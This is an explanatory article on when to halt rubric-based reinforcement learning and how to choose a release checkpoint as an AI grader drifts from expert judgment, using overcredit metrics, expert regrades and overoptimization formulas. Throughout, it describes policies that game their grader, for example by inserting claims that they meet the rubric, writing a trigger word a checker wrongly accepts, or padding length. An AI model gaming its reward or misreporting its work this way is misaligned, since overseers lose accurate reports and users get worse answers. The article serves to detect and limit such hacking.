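# When to Stop Reinforcement Learning, and Which Checkpoint to Ship, as the Grader Diverges from Experts

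## The decision, and what is measured to make it

Reinforcement learning against a rubric trains language models on tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice or research planning. The model being trained, the policy, writes responses to prompts. An AI judge, the rubric grader, scores each response against a list of criteria, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader's score, called the proxy reward, stands in for the expert score, which the same responses would earn if qualified people applied the same rubric. These scores can diverge during a long run. The developer then has to decide whether to stop training, whether to return to an earlier saved copy of the policy (a checkpoint), and which checkpoint to release.

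Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, recorded a run of this kind. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the rubric grader. Every 20 steps, they had both the grader and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. Both scores rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the grader's kept climbing, to 72%.

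Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger AI judge, marked these answers in place of experts. The run is therefore evidence about experts only to the extent that this reference judge agrees with them. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the reference judge would shift its curve up or down but could not change its shape. They concede that errors that change along with the policy could. They did not train against the reference judge because it was 20 times as expensive. They could afford it for periodic checks but not for every response at every step, and experts cost far more still.

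### The rubric reward loop

A training step begins with one prompt and several responses to it, 16 in the run above. The rubric grader reads each response and marks every criterion as met or unmet. A formula then turns the verdicts into a single number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

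where $g_k$ is 1 if the grader marks criterion $k$ as met and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. Faults carry negative weights, so a response earns those points by avoiding the fault. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for stating the maximum dose and −2 for inventing a reference. A response that advises emergency care, omits the dose and invents nothing scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats training on checkable answers, as in mathematics, as the special case of a rubric with a single criterion.

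The update depends on how the responses to a prompt compare with one another. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in most of this work, turns each reward into an advantage, $A_i = (R_i - \bar{R})/s$, where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the group of responses and $s$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. Four responses with rewards of 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the first more likely and the last less likely. After some number of these steps, the developer saves a checkpoint.

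This arithmetic determines which grading errors matter. If the grader wrongly credits the same criterion in all 16 responses, the error cancels, but if it wrongly credits one response and correctly refuses the others, that response's score rises relative to its group and training reinforces whatever led to the credit. Late in a run, all the responses in a group can also earn full credit, and the rubric then can't rank them. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a run in which this happened at step 600 in 41.2% of prompt groups, each with eight responses.

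Instead of adding up verdicts on each criterion, some developers have the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall score. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares the two approaches in a medical model. After 200 steps, scoring criterion by criterion gave the higher result on HealthBench Hard before adjusting for length (56.19 against 50.50), but answers grew to about twice the length, and the developers chose the single score for that stage of training. Criterion-level verdicts have an advantage for monitoring because an expert can check them one at a time.

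### Agreement, overcredit and undercredit

When an expert applies the same rubric to the same response, every criterion ends up with two verdicts.

| | Expert: met | Expert: unmet |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: met** | Agreement | Overcredit |
| **Grader: unmet** | Undercredit | Agreement |

Agreement is the share of all criteria on which the grader and the expert give the same verdict. Overcredit is the share that the grader marks as met and the expert marks as unmet, and undercredit is the share that the grader marks as unmet and the expert marks as met. The three add up to 100%. If all criteria have equal weight, the grader's pass rate exceeds the expert's by overcredit minus undercredit.

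The agreement rate doesn't show whether a grader's errors give too much credit or too little. Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate graders on medical answers, using a panel of three frontier models in place of experts. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of criteria and GPT-5-mini on 91.0%. But GPT-OSS-20B overcredited 5.0% and undercredited 4.5%, while GPT-5-mini overcredited 7.7% and undercredited 1.4%. GPT-5-mini's errors are probably more dangerous for training, because overcredit rewards responses for criteria they don't meet. Late in the run that opened this section, overcredit against the reference judge averaged 40.4%. Undercredit at step 600 was at most 3.1% in any run that Yang and colleagues examined.

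Base rates distort agreement too. If experts mark 95% of a set of criteria as unmet, a grader that marks every criterion as unmet agrees with them 95% of the time, even though it cannot tell met criteria from unmet ones. *QUBRIC* (2026) therefore reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The grader in the example has a kappa of zero because $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.95.

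### Why agreement before training may not last

Developers commonly test a grader before the run starts, on answers from the untrained model. In the medical test just described, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and overcredited 10.3%. Those figures are averages over the answers the model wrote at the time. Training then shifts the model towards answers the grader scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A phrase that reliably leads the grader to mark an unmet criterion as "met" may become common after 300 steps even if it was rare in the first sample.

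Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this using only the criteria that the grader had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint. In their medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at the first evaluation and 65% later in training. The increase is a real deterioration because both figures use the same measure, but neither is comparable with the 10.3% above, which counts all criteria. *OPD Before RL* describes one way this deterioration can happen. Responses increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation the prompt asked for, and the judge could give them high scores.

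The problem predates rubrics. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the reward came from a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Its accuracy dropped when both answers scored highly, and training pushes answers toward high scores.

Developers cannot detect exploitation from the proxy reward curve alone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true reward, a bias term and noise. Exploitation occurs when optimization increases the bias term while true reward stays flat or falls, but in an ordinary run the developer sees only the sum.

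### Regrading on-policy samples

An on-policy expert regrade can separate the parts. The developer has the current checkpoint answer a fixed set of prompts that training did not use, then gives the responses and the rubric to qualified experts. The experts mark each criterion without seeing the grader's verdicts or the training step, and the developer fills in the table above. Repeating this on the same prompts at later checkpoints gives a curve of expert scores to compare with the proxy reward. Each checkpoint needs new responses, because expert verdicts on step-100 answers describe only the policy at step 100.

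Few published studies do all of this. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses at each of ten checkpoints between steps 20 and 200 of a mathematics run. Two of them marked the 664 criteria involved and agreed with the training grader on 89.3% (kappa 0.76). This human regrade of on-policy samples is reassuring, but the paper pools the checkpoints, so a steady slide from 95% agreement to 84% would produce almost the same figure. Separate results for each checkpoint would not have shown much more, because the sampling error is large with only about 66 criteria per checkpoint.

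*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) is a good example of blinding. Three authors rated 150 responses for harmfulness without knowing which policy had written them, at what training step, or what score the judge had given. *CLR-voyance* (2026) is stronger on expertise. Four board-certified physicians, a senior and a junior in each of two specialties, edited the rubrics and then used them to grade the trained model's answers. However, they graded only one model, so the results don't show how expert grades change over training.

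The labour involved explains much of the shortage. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had 25 machine learning experts compare research plans from a trained policy and its starting model on 100 prompts. Three experts judged each prompt, and each comparison took 45 minutes, for a total of 225 hours. If grading one plan takes half as long as comparing two, regrading ten checkpoints with the same number of prompts and experts per prompt would take about 1,125 hours.

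A regrade on the training rubric also misses whatever the rubric omits. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics until its coverage of the criteria levelled off. Meanwhile, its answers grew longer and less accurate, and GPT-5.4, as a reference judge without the rubric, preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 10.6% of the time. Experts who grade on the same rubric could miss such a decline, so it seems prudent to ask them for an overall judgment as well.

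### Experts and the judges that replace them

Experts are the intended standard, but they disagree with one another. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scored student writing criterion by criterion, and their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 medical criteria and 5 of 31 economics criteria. Some of what a regrade counts as overcredit may therefore come from criteria that two experts would also read differently. When several people mark the same responses, their agreement with one another gives a baseline for the grader's agreement with them. In the blinded study of harmfulness, the judge agreed with the annotators almost as much as they agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.786 and 0.807 respectively).

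Many experiments still use a reference judge in place of experts, and checks on that substitution give mixed results. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights "met" and "unmet" verdicts equally. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, within the range of agreement that other studies report between experts. However, the answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from a policy trained against a grader for hundreds of steps. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), AI judges scored 72 to 76 on the same measure, at least 12 points below the best human agreement. Goel and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.297 between a jury of frontier models and the consensus of their experts. They interpreted the jury's verdicts as noisy on single items but useful in aggregate.

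Agreement within a panel of AI judges is weak evidence that the panel agrees with experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) rewrote the rubric clauses on which five AI judges disagreed most. On a benchmark of text summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other (alpha rose by 0.069), but the study detected no increase in their agreement with experts. A laboratory training the strongest model available also has no stronger model to use as the reference judge, and Goel and colleagues conclude that it would need human experts even for the checks made during development.

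### Halting, returning and releasing

To decide whether to halt a run, the developer has to predict whether later checkpoints will be better than the current one, so the useful evidence is a trend over several recent expert regrades. The developer needs this evidence quickly, because the run keeps using compute while the experts read. Halting too early loses the gains from further training, but the developer can often recover them by resuming the run if the full training state was saved.

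The decision to return to an earlier checkpoint should rest on a direct comparison with the later one, preferably with the same experts scoring both on the same prompts. Falling agreement between the grader and experts does not justify returning, because a policy can learn real improvements and ways of fooling the grader at the same time. Its expert score may still be rising while overcredit grows, in which case returning discards real progress. If the developer plans to resume training from the earlier checkpoint, the grader, the rubric or the training settings must change, or the policy is likely to learn the same exploits again.

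A team can choose which checkpoint to release without stopping training early. *Autorubric* (2026) measured rubric scores on 81 validation prompts every five steps. Training ran to step 49, but the paper reported the checkpoint from step 25, which had the highest of the ten scores, 0.795. The score had dropped to 0.629 by step 45. The paper also cautions that scores on the prompts used to pick a checkpoint do not independently confirm its quality.

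A release decision therefore needs fresh prompts and evidence on matters the rubric leaves out, because the errors it misses reach users. For example, a medical policy that has learned to sound complete gives its bad advice to patients. Developers have long saved their most expensive evidence for this decision. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta relied on model-based scores during development and had people validate the major versions.

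Goel and colleagues divided the work in a similar way. Their policy's score from its own grader kept rising, a reference judge's scores began to diverge from the grader's near step 120, and they selected step 100. The experts saw output only after that selection, and they preferred the trained policy's plans to the starting model's in 70% of annotations. This is good evidence that training helped, but no expert compared step 100 with step 80 or step 140, so we don't know whether it was the better choice.

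## How reward gain trades against lost agreement

During a long run, the proxy reward usually rises while the grader's agreement with experts falls. A developer can use an expert regrade to work out whether the gain is worth the loss.

Let G be the proxy reward, E the expert score, O overcredit and U undercredit, each as a share of the rubric's total weight on the same responses. Let B be the share that both grader and expert credit. The grader credits everything in B and O, so G = B + O. The expert credits everything in B and U, so E = B + U. Subtracting one from the other gives

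$$E = G - O + U$$

and agreement is what remains after both kinds of error:

$$A = 1 - O - U$$

For a criterion that describes a fault, "credit" means that the grader found no fault, so overcredit includes faults the grader overlooked.

All the quantities in the equation G − E = O − U must use the same weights. Yang and colleagues report one run, with a 4-billion-parameter model, in which the grader's score exceeded the reference judge's by 44.4 points on average, while overcredit averaged 41.2%. This would be impossible if the weights were the same, because G − E cannot exceed O. Their scores probably use rubric weights, while their overcredit figure counts criteria equally.

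A grader can give credit it should withhold or withhold credit it should give. Agreement depends on the sum of these two errors, while score inflation depends on the first minus the second. This is why GPT-5-mini could agree with a panel of AI judges slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B did, yet inflate scores more, in tests by Mahmoud and colleagues.

Between two checkpoints, the change in expert score is

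$$\Delta E = \Delta G - \Delta(O - U)$$

Training therefore helps only while G rises by more than O − U does.

### Three checkpoints

In this invented example, experts have regraded three checkpoints of one run. All figures are percentages of the rubric's weight.

| Checkpoint | G | O | U | O − U | E | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 58 | 86 |
| 2 | 75 | 15 | 3 | 12 | 63 | 82 |
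| 3 | 82 | 23 | 2 | 21 | 61 | 75 |

From checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2, G rises by 15 points and O − U by 10, so the expert score rises by 5. From checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 3, G rises by 7 and O − U by 9, so the expert score falls by 2. Checkpoint 2 has the highest expert score of the three, although its agreement is 4 points lower than checkpoint 1's.

Of the 15-point rise in proxy reward, five points are real improvement, seven are additional overcredit, and three come from a fall in undercredit, where the grader withholds credit that experts would give. The fall in undercredit raises agreement without raising the expert score.

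### What an agreement floor can miss

If the developer had decided to halt the run once agreement fell below 85%, the run would have stopped at checkpoint 2 and the developer would have gone back to checkpoint 1, giving up 5 points of expert score. A floor of 80% would have led to the right checkpoint, but the developer could not have known that in advance.

G and A alone leave a wide range for E. E is G − (1 − A) if all the disagreement is overcredit, and G + (1 − A) if it is all undercredit. Checkpoint 1 could have an expert score anywhere from 46 to 74, and checkpoint 2 anywhere from 57 to 93. For checkpoint 3 the formulas give 57 to 107, but the upper limit is 93, because undercredit can occur only on the 18% of the rubric that the grader refused. Checkpoints 2 and 3 have the same range, so a developer who knows only G and A can't tell which is better. The developer could prove from G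 and A alone that checkpoint 2 beats checkpoint 1 only if G rose by more than 32 points, the sum of their disagreement rates.

An agreement floor can also let a bad run continue. If O rises from 8 to 12 while U falls from 6 to 2, agreement stays at 86%. If G also rises from 60 to 63, the expert score drops from 58 to 53.

Agreement becomes more useful when undercredit is small. The two equations combine into E = G + A − 1 + 2U, so if U is steady and close to zero, G + A follows the expert score closely. Undercredit was close to zero late in the runs of Yang and colleagues, but even then small changes in it can matter. In the example, G + A is 157 at both checkpoint 2 and checkpoint 3, but the expert score differs by 2 points because U falls by one point.

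Recording the two errors separately therefore makes sense. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, recommends this and advises developers to measure both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

Persistent grading errors are not in themselves a reason to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with their stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel unanimously rejected 15–21% of newly credited medical criteria and 19–28% of newly credited science criteria. Neither share trended upward, and the medical policy's HealthBench score was still improving at the last checkpoint. AI judges rather than experts made these comparisons, but the results show that a run can keep improving while a sizeable share of its new credit is wrong.

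### Why a constant bias does not move the best stopping point

If O − U equals the same number b at every checkpoint, then E = G − b. The curves for E and G then have the same shape and peak at the same step, whether b is 2 points or 30. Only a change in O − U can separate the peaks, so measuring a grader's average generosity once before training is little help in deciding when to stop.

A grader with constant error rates has the same property, even though its O and U change as the policy improves. Let ρ⁺ be the share of expert-unmet criteria that the grader credits, and ρ⁻ the share of expert-met criteria that it refuses. Gupta and Joshi give an equation for rewards on whole answers which, applied to criteria, becomes

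$$G = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,E$$

As long as the two rates add up to less than 1, G rises whenever E rises, and again both peak together.

Agreement can fall in such a run even though the grader is no worse than before. For a strict grader with ρ⁺ = 10% and ρ⁻ = 30%, if the expert score rises from 50 to 70, the proxy reward rises from 40 to 52 and agreement falls from 80% to 76%. Agreement falls because the answers now meet more of the criteria, and a strict grader makes more errors on criteria that are met. With a lenient grader, agreement should instead rise as answers improve. Gupta and Joshi find that rubric judges err mostly by accepting too much, so falling agreement in rubric training is a warning that error rates have changed, but it doesn't show that the expert score has peaked.

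Error rates are likely to stay constant only if the policy can't learn to trigger the errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the reward was inverted for 40% of the training questions. The policy could not exploit these random errors, and it still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another experiment, by Egashira and colleagues, the checker wrongly accepted responses that contained the word "python". The policy could easily write that word, and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

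The result about constant bias applies to choosing among existing checkpoints. A grader with constant error rates may still produce a worse run, because its errors shrink the reward gap between good and bad responses, which slows learning.

### Charging more for dangerous errors

The expert score treats all points alike. If a rubric gives equal weight to a drug dose and to clear formatting, a policy can make up for errors in the one with gains in the other. A developer can charge extra for overcredit on safety-critical criteria by ranking checkpoints on

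$$V = E - \lambda S$$

where S is overcredit on those criteria alone, a part of O, and λ is the extra charge per point.

Suppose S is 1, 4 and 6 at the three checkpoints of the example. With λ = 1, V is 57, 59 and 55, so checkpoint 2 is still the best. With λ = 2, V is 56, 55 and 49, so checkpoint 1 is the best. The choice changes at λ = 5/3, where the penalty for checkpoint 2's 3 extra points of dangerous overcredit cancels its 5-point gain in expert score over checkpoint 1. The penalty can also move the choice to a later checkpoint. If S had fallen to 1 at checkpoint 3, V there would be 59 with λ = 2, the highest of the three.

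With any fixed λ, a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh a dangerous error. *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, avoids this by setting the whole reward to zero if any safety-critical criterion is unmet. Models routinely met 10 of 11 criteria on a task and still scored zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives zero reward when a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents for safety, is less severe. It divides the rubric into dimensions and, when an agent breaks a non-negotiable rule, gives a penalty score for that rule's dimension.

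*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that ordinary weighted sums give each criterion a fixed weight however hard it is to meet, so a policy can gain reward by meeting easy criteria instead of the one that matters. The paper groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of them.

These designs change the training reward, but a developer could apply the same gates to expert verdicts when comparing checkpoints. In training, the gate usually depends on the grader's verdict, so if the model can fool the grader on a safety-critical criterion, the gate increases the reward for doing so. *HealthCraft* and *RUBAS* reduce this risk by using programmatic checks for many criteria, such as searching the log to see whether the model placed a medical order.

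For a release decision, it is probably better to penalize every safety-critical criterion that experts mark as unmet, even if the grader also marked it as unmet, because a dangerous dose is just as dangerous to the patient either way. Overcredit matters more when deciding whether to continue training, because training rewards the errors the grader misses and can make them more common.

### When a hard agreement floor is defensible

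If the developer only wants to ship the best checkpoint and the expert score is well measured, an agreement floor can't help, because it either changes nothing or excludes the best checkpoint. A floor makes sense in some other situations.

The clearest case is when the developer will use the grader again. A team may plan to start another training run from the chosen checkpoint, or to use the grader to filter data or monitor the released model. In the example, checkpoint 2 is worth 5 more points than checkpoint 1, but the grader is wrong about 18% of checkpoint 2's output, compared with 14% of checkpoint 1's, and those errors would carry over into the later work. For a further training run, a ceiling on overcredit would be better than a floor on agreement, because wrongly refused points lower agreement as much as wrongly granted ones.

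A floor is also defensible when the expert score is poorly measured, for instance because few experts were available. With agreement at 85% or above, the expert score is within 15 points of the proxy reward, so the floor limits how wrong the proxy reward can be. A small sample may also be more likely to detect a fall in agreement than a fall in the expert score, since agreement falls by 7 points between checkpoints 2 and 3 while the expert score falls by only 2. But the same sample might also show the 4-point fall in agreement from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2, and lead developers to stop a run that was improving. A sensible compromise is to collect more expert grades when agreement drops below the floor, and to halt only if they confirm a decline.

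### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs no expert scores during the run, but the developer must supply in advance a limit on how far the proxy reward can differ from the true one. The paper covers small, fully specified decision problems, not language models.

Such a problem has a finite number of states and actions. The occupancy measure η of a policy lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected return, η · R, is the sum of each frequency times its corresponding reward. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy through the polytope in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

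Let θ be the angle between the proxy and true reward directions, after projecting both into the space the polytope occupies. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. If θ is less than 90°, a policy that starts inside the polytope and moves straight along the proxy direction also gains true reward. Eventually it reaches a side of the polytope and has to turn and move along the surface. The proxy reward still rises, but more slowly for each unit of movement, and the true reward may rise or fall. As training continues, the policy reaches more sides and turns further from the proxy direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

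Let α be the angle between the policy's current movement and the proxy direction. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the opposite side of the proxy from the movement, so the movement and the true reward are α + θ apart. Once that sum exceeds 90°, some true reward consistent with the developer's limit would fall. In terms of quantities measured at successive policies $\pi_i$ and $\pi_{i+1}$, the rule is to stop at the first i where

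$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

Here $J_1$ is the expected proxy return, $R_1$ is the proxy reward and $M$ is the projection. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of movement, and $\lVert M R_1 \rVert$ is its largest possible value. Training must stop when the gain falls below 17% of that maximum if the limit is 10°, or below 87% of it if the limit is 60°.

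If the true angle is within the limit, the true reward never falls before the rule stops training. If the proxy gain per unit of movement also declines steadily through the run, no other policy along the run has a higher minimum return, over all the true rewards the limit allows, than the one at the stopping point. If the decline is not steady, the rule may stop at a worse point, but the true reward still doesn't fall before then. If the true angle exceeds the limit, the rule guarantees nothing, and the outcome can be as bad as training without it.

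Karwowski and colleagues tested this on gridworlds, randomly generated problems and other small environments. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost on average about 10% of true reward in the random problems and about 44% in a gridworld with a cliff. These losses occur because the rule stops training as soon as any permitted true reward would fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. They were smaller when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential, and the same condition justifies a strict agreement floor.

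### Why the angle is hard to bound for a language model

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, which makes too many possible states to list. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating occupancy from sampled outputs, but they warn that this may take a lot of computation and be noisy. They could not compute the exact projection even for many of their own test problems. Language-model developers often measure movement by KL distance, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to their outputs, but the theorem isn't stated for that measure.

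The limit on θ is a more serious difficulty. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle directly from expert judgment. But experts can grade only the responses they are given, whereas the angle depends on rewards for all possible behaviour, including behaviour the policy has not yet learned. If a phrase that fools the grader appears in one of every 100,000 answers from the untrained model, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing it, so the experts would probably report close agreement.

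Readers raised this objection when the team posted a summary, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. One commenter argued that proxies usually go wrong by failing completely in new circumstances, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to breed snakes. Setting a limit on the angle means assuming that such failures won't happen. Another commenter doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent through a polytope. This second objection is less damaging, because the guarantee against a fall holds whatever path training takes. The first is harder to answer because it concerns the one assumption the guarantee needs.

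Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and true rewards correlate on the behaviour of a starting policy, which is easier to check, and they accept that the correlation may break down during training. They derive a penalty on how far the policy's occupancy measure moves from the starting one, rather than a stopping point, and this guarantees a lower limit on the change in true reward. The penalty's strength is proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where r is the correlation (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, 2026), so raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the required penalty by about two thirds. A developer could estimate r by having experts regrade the untrained model's answers, although rare, large errors could still distort the estimate. The penalty applies throughout the run, and the developer would still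 need expert scores from later checkpoints to find the best one.

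## Early stopping in experiments with a simulated gold reward

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule is for a developer who has no measurements of true quality during the run. Other researchers have studied the opposite case, in which every checkpoint has a quality score, by using a large AI model in place of the expert. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the experiments that most later work on overoptimization builds on. In these experiments, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold score, which stands in for true quality, rises and then falls. This suggests stopping when the gold score peaks.

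Early stopping is an old technique in supervised learning, where developers stop training once errors on held-out examples begin to rise. Held-out prompts alone don't help here, because a policy that has learned to fool its grader fools it on new prompts too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, similarly distinguishes gaming a proxy from memorizing training data.

### A large model in place of experts

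Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted many precise measurements of quality, which would have cost too much to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. A reward model is a language model adapted to give each answer a single score, usually after training on human comparisons between answers. The team labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one in each of 100,000 pairs. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The proxy reward came from these smaller models rather than from a rubric.

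The team then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, separately using reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Increasing n optimizes harder against the proxy, as does training for more steps.

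The experiments measured this pressure by KL distance. For best-of-n, the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so it is about 6 for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000. In reinforcement learning, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Its square root, d, therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, which makes d a convenient scale for deciding when to stop.

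### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. Two formulas then fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization offsets that gain.

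The peak is where the slope is zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(One figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

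In an invented reinforcement learning run with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d* = e² ≈ 7.4, which is a KL distance of about 55. The gold score there is 0.2 × 7.4 ≈ 1.48.

| KL distance | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.39 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.88 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

The curve is flat near the top, so any checkpoint at a KL distance between 25 and 100 has at least 94% of the peak score. If the peak falls at step 300 and d grows in proportion to steps, that range covers roughly steps 200 to 400. But a long overrun can erase the whole gain, which under this formula happens when d reaches e ≈ 2.7 times its value at the peak, whatever α and β are.

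A developer could also use the formula to forecast the peak. Dividing the score by d gives α − β log d, a straight line in log d, so two early checkpoints are enough to estimate both constants. From the exact scores at d = 2.5 and d = 5, a developer would correctly predict a peak at a KL distance of 55. If the second score were wrong by 0.05 in either direction, the prediction would move to 41 or 75. Stopping at either distance would still give a score less than 2% below the peak, provided the run follows the formula.

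The best-of-n formula passed a strict test of this kind. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They chose it because it fitted better than the alternatives, and it probably fails at the very start of training because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy size, while β fell as the proxies grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher with larger proxies. Training proxies on more comparisons also raised gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance.

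### Why random errors alone produce no decline

Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent random noise Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among answers with proxy score c, the average gold score is

$$E[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the gold scores have variance 3 and the noise has variance 1, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.75 points of gold reward. The proxy overstates the gain, but the gold score never falls, so the developer has no reason to stop. Gao and colleagues show that roughly the same holds for non-normal noise that stays within a narrow range. Their result doesn't cover noise with rare, very large errors.

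A decline can occur when the policy begins to write answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Suppose longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data. The proxy learns to reward length, which is harmless until the policy writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps but still earns a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues think that this effect accounts for most of β, and that ordinary noise makes α smaller for the gold score than for the proxy. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not test it separately.

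### Penalties and constraints in place of a stop

Many developers add a KL penalty to the reward to keep the policy from moving too far from the initial model. The penalty grows as the policy makes its answers more likely than the initial model would have. Gao and colleagues trained the same policy with several penalty weights and found that a heavier penalty made the run settle at a shorter KL distance, with the same gold score that an unpenalized run had at that distance. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. At a given distance, it raised the proxy reward but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them.

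The team warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. PPO limits how far each update moves from the recent policy, which also slowed the drift from the initial model. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but the team could not explain why.

If the equivalence holds, early stopping is more convenient than a penalty, because one unpenalized run produces checkpoints at many distances that the developer can choose from afterwards. A penalty weight has to be set before the run, and trying another weight requires another run.

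Results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) are compatible with this. Coste, Anwar and colleagues used open models, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, and flipped 25% of the comparison labels to imitate disagreement between people. With a single proxy, a penalty weight of 0.2 kept the gold score from declining but made its final value considerably lower, as would also happen if a run stopped well before its peak.

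They got better results by changing the reward. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, then rewarded each answer with either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Under the first rule, a policy gains nothing from a flaw in one proxy if another proxy scores the answer correctly. Both rules reduced overoptimization in PPO, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss in performance. When the gold curve levels off instead of falling, the exact stopping point matters much less. But the experiments ran for only 3,000 steps, and five proxies trained on the same data can share the same flaw. A developer could imitate the method by crediting a rubric criterion only if several different graders credit it, but grading would cost several times as much.

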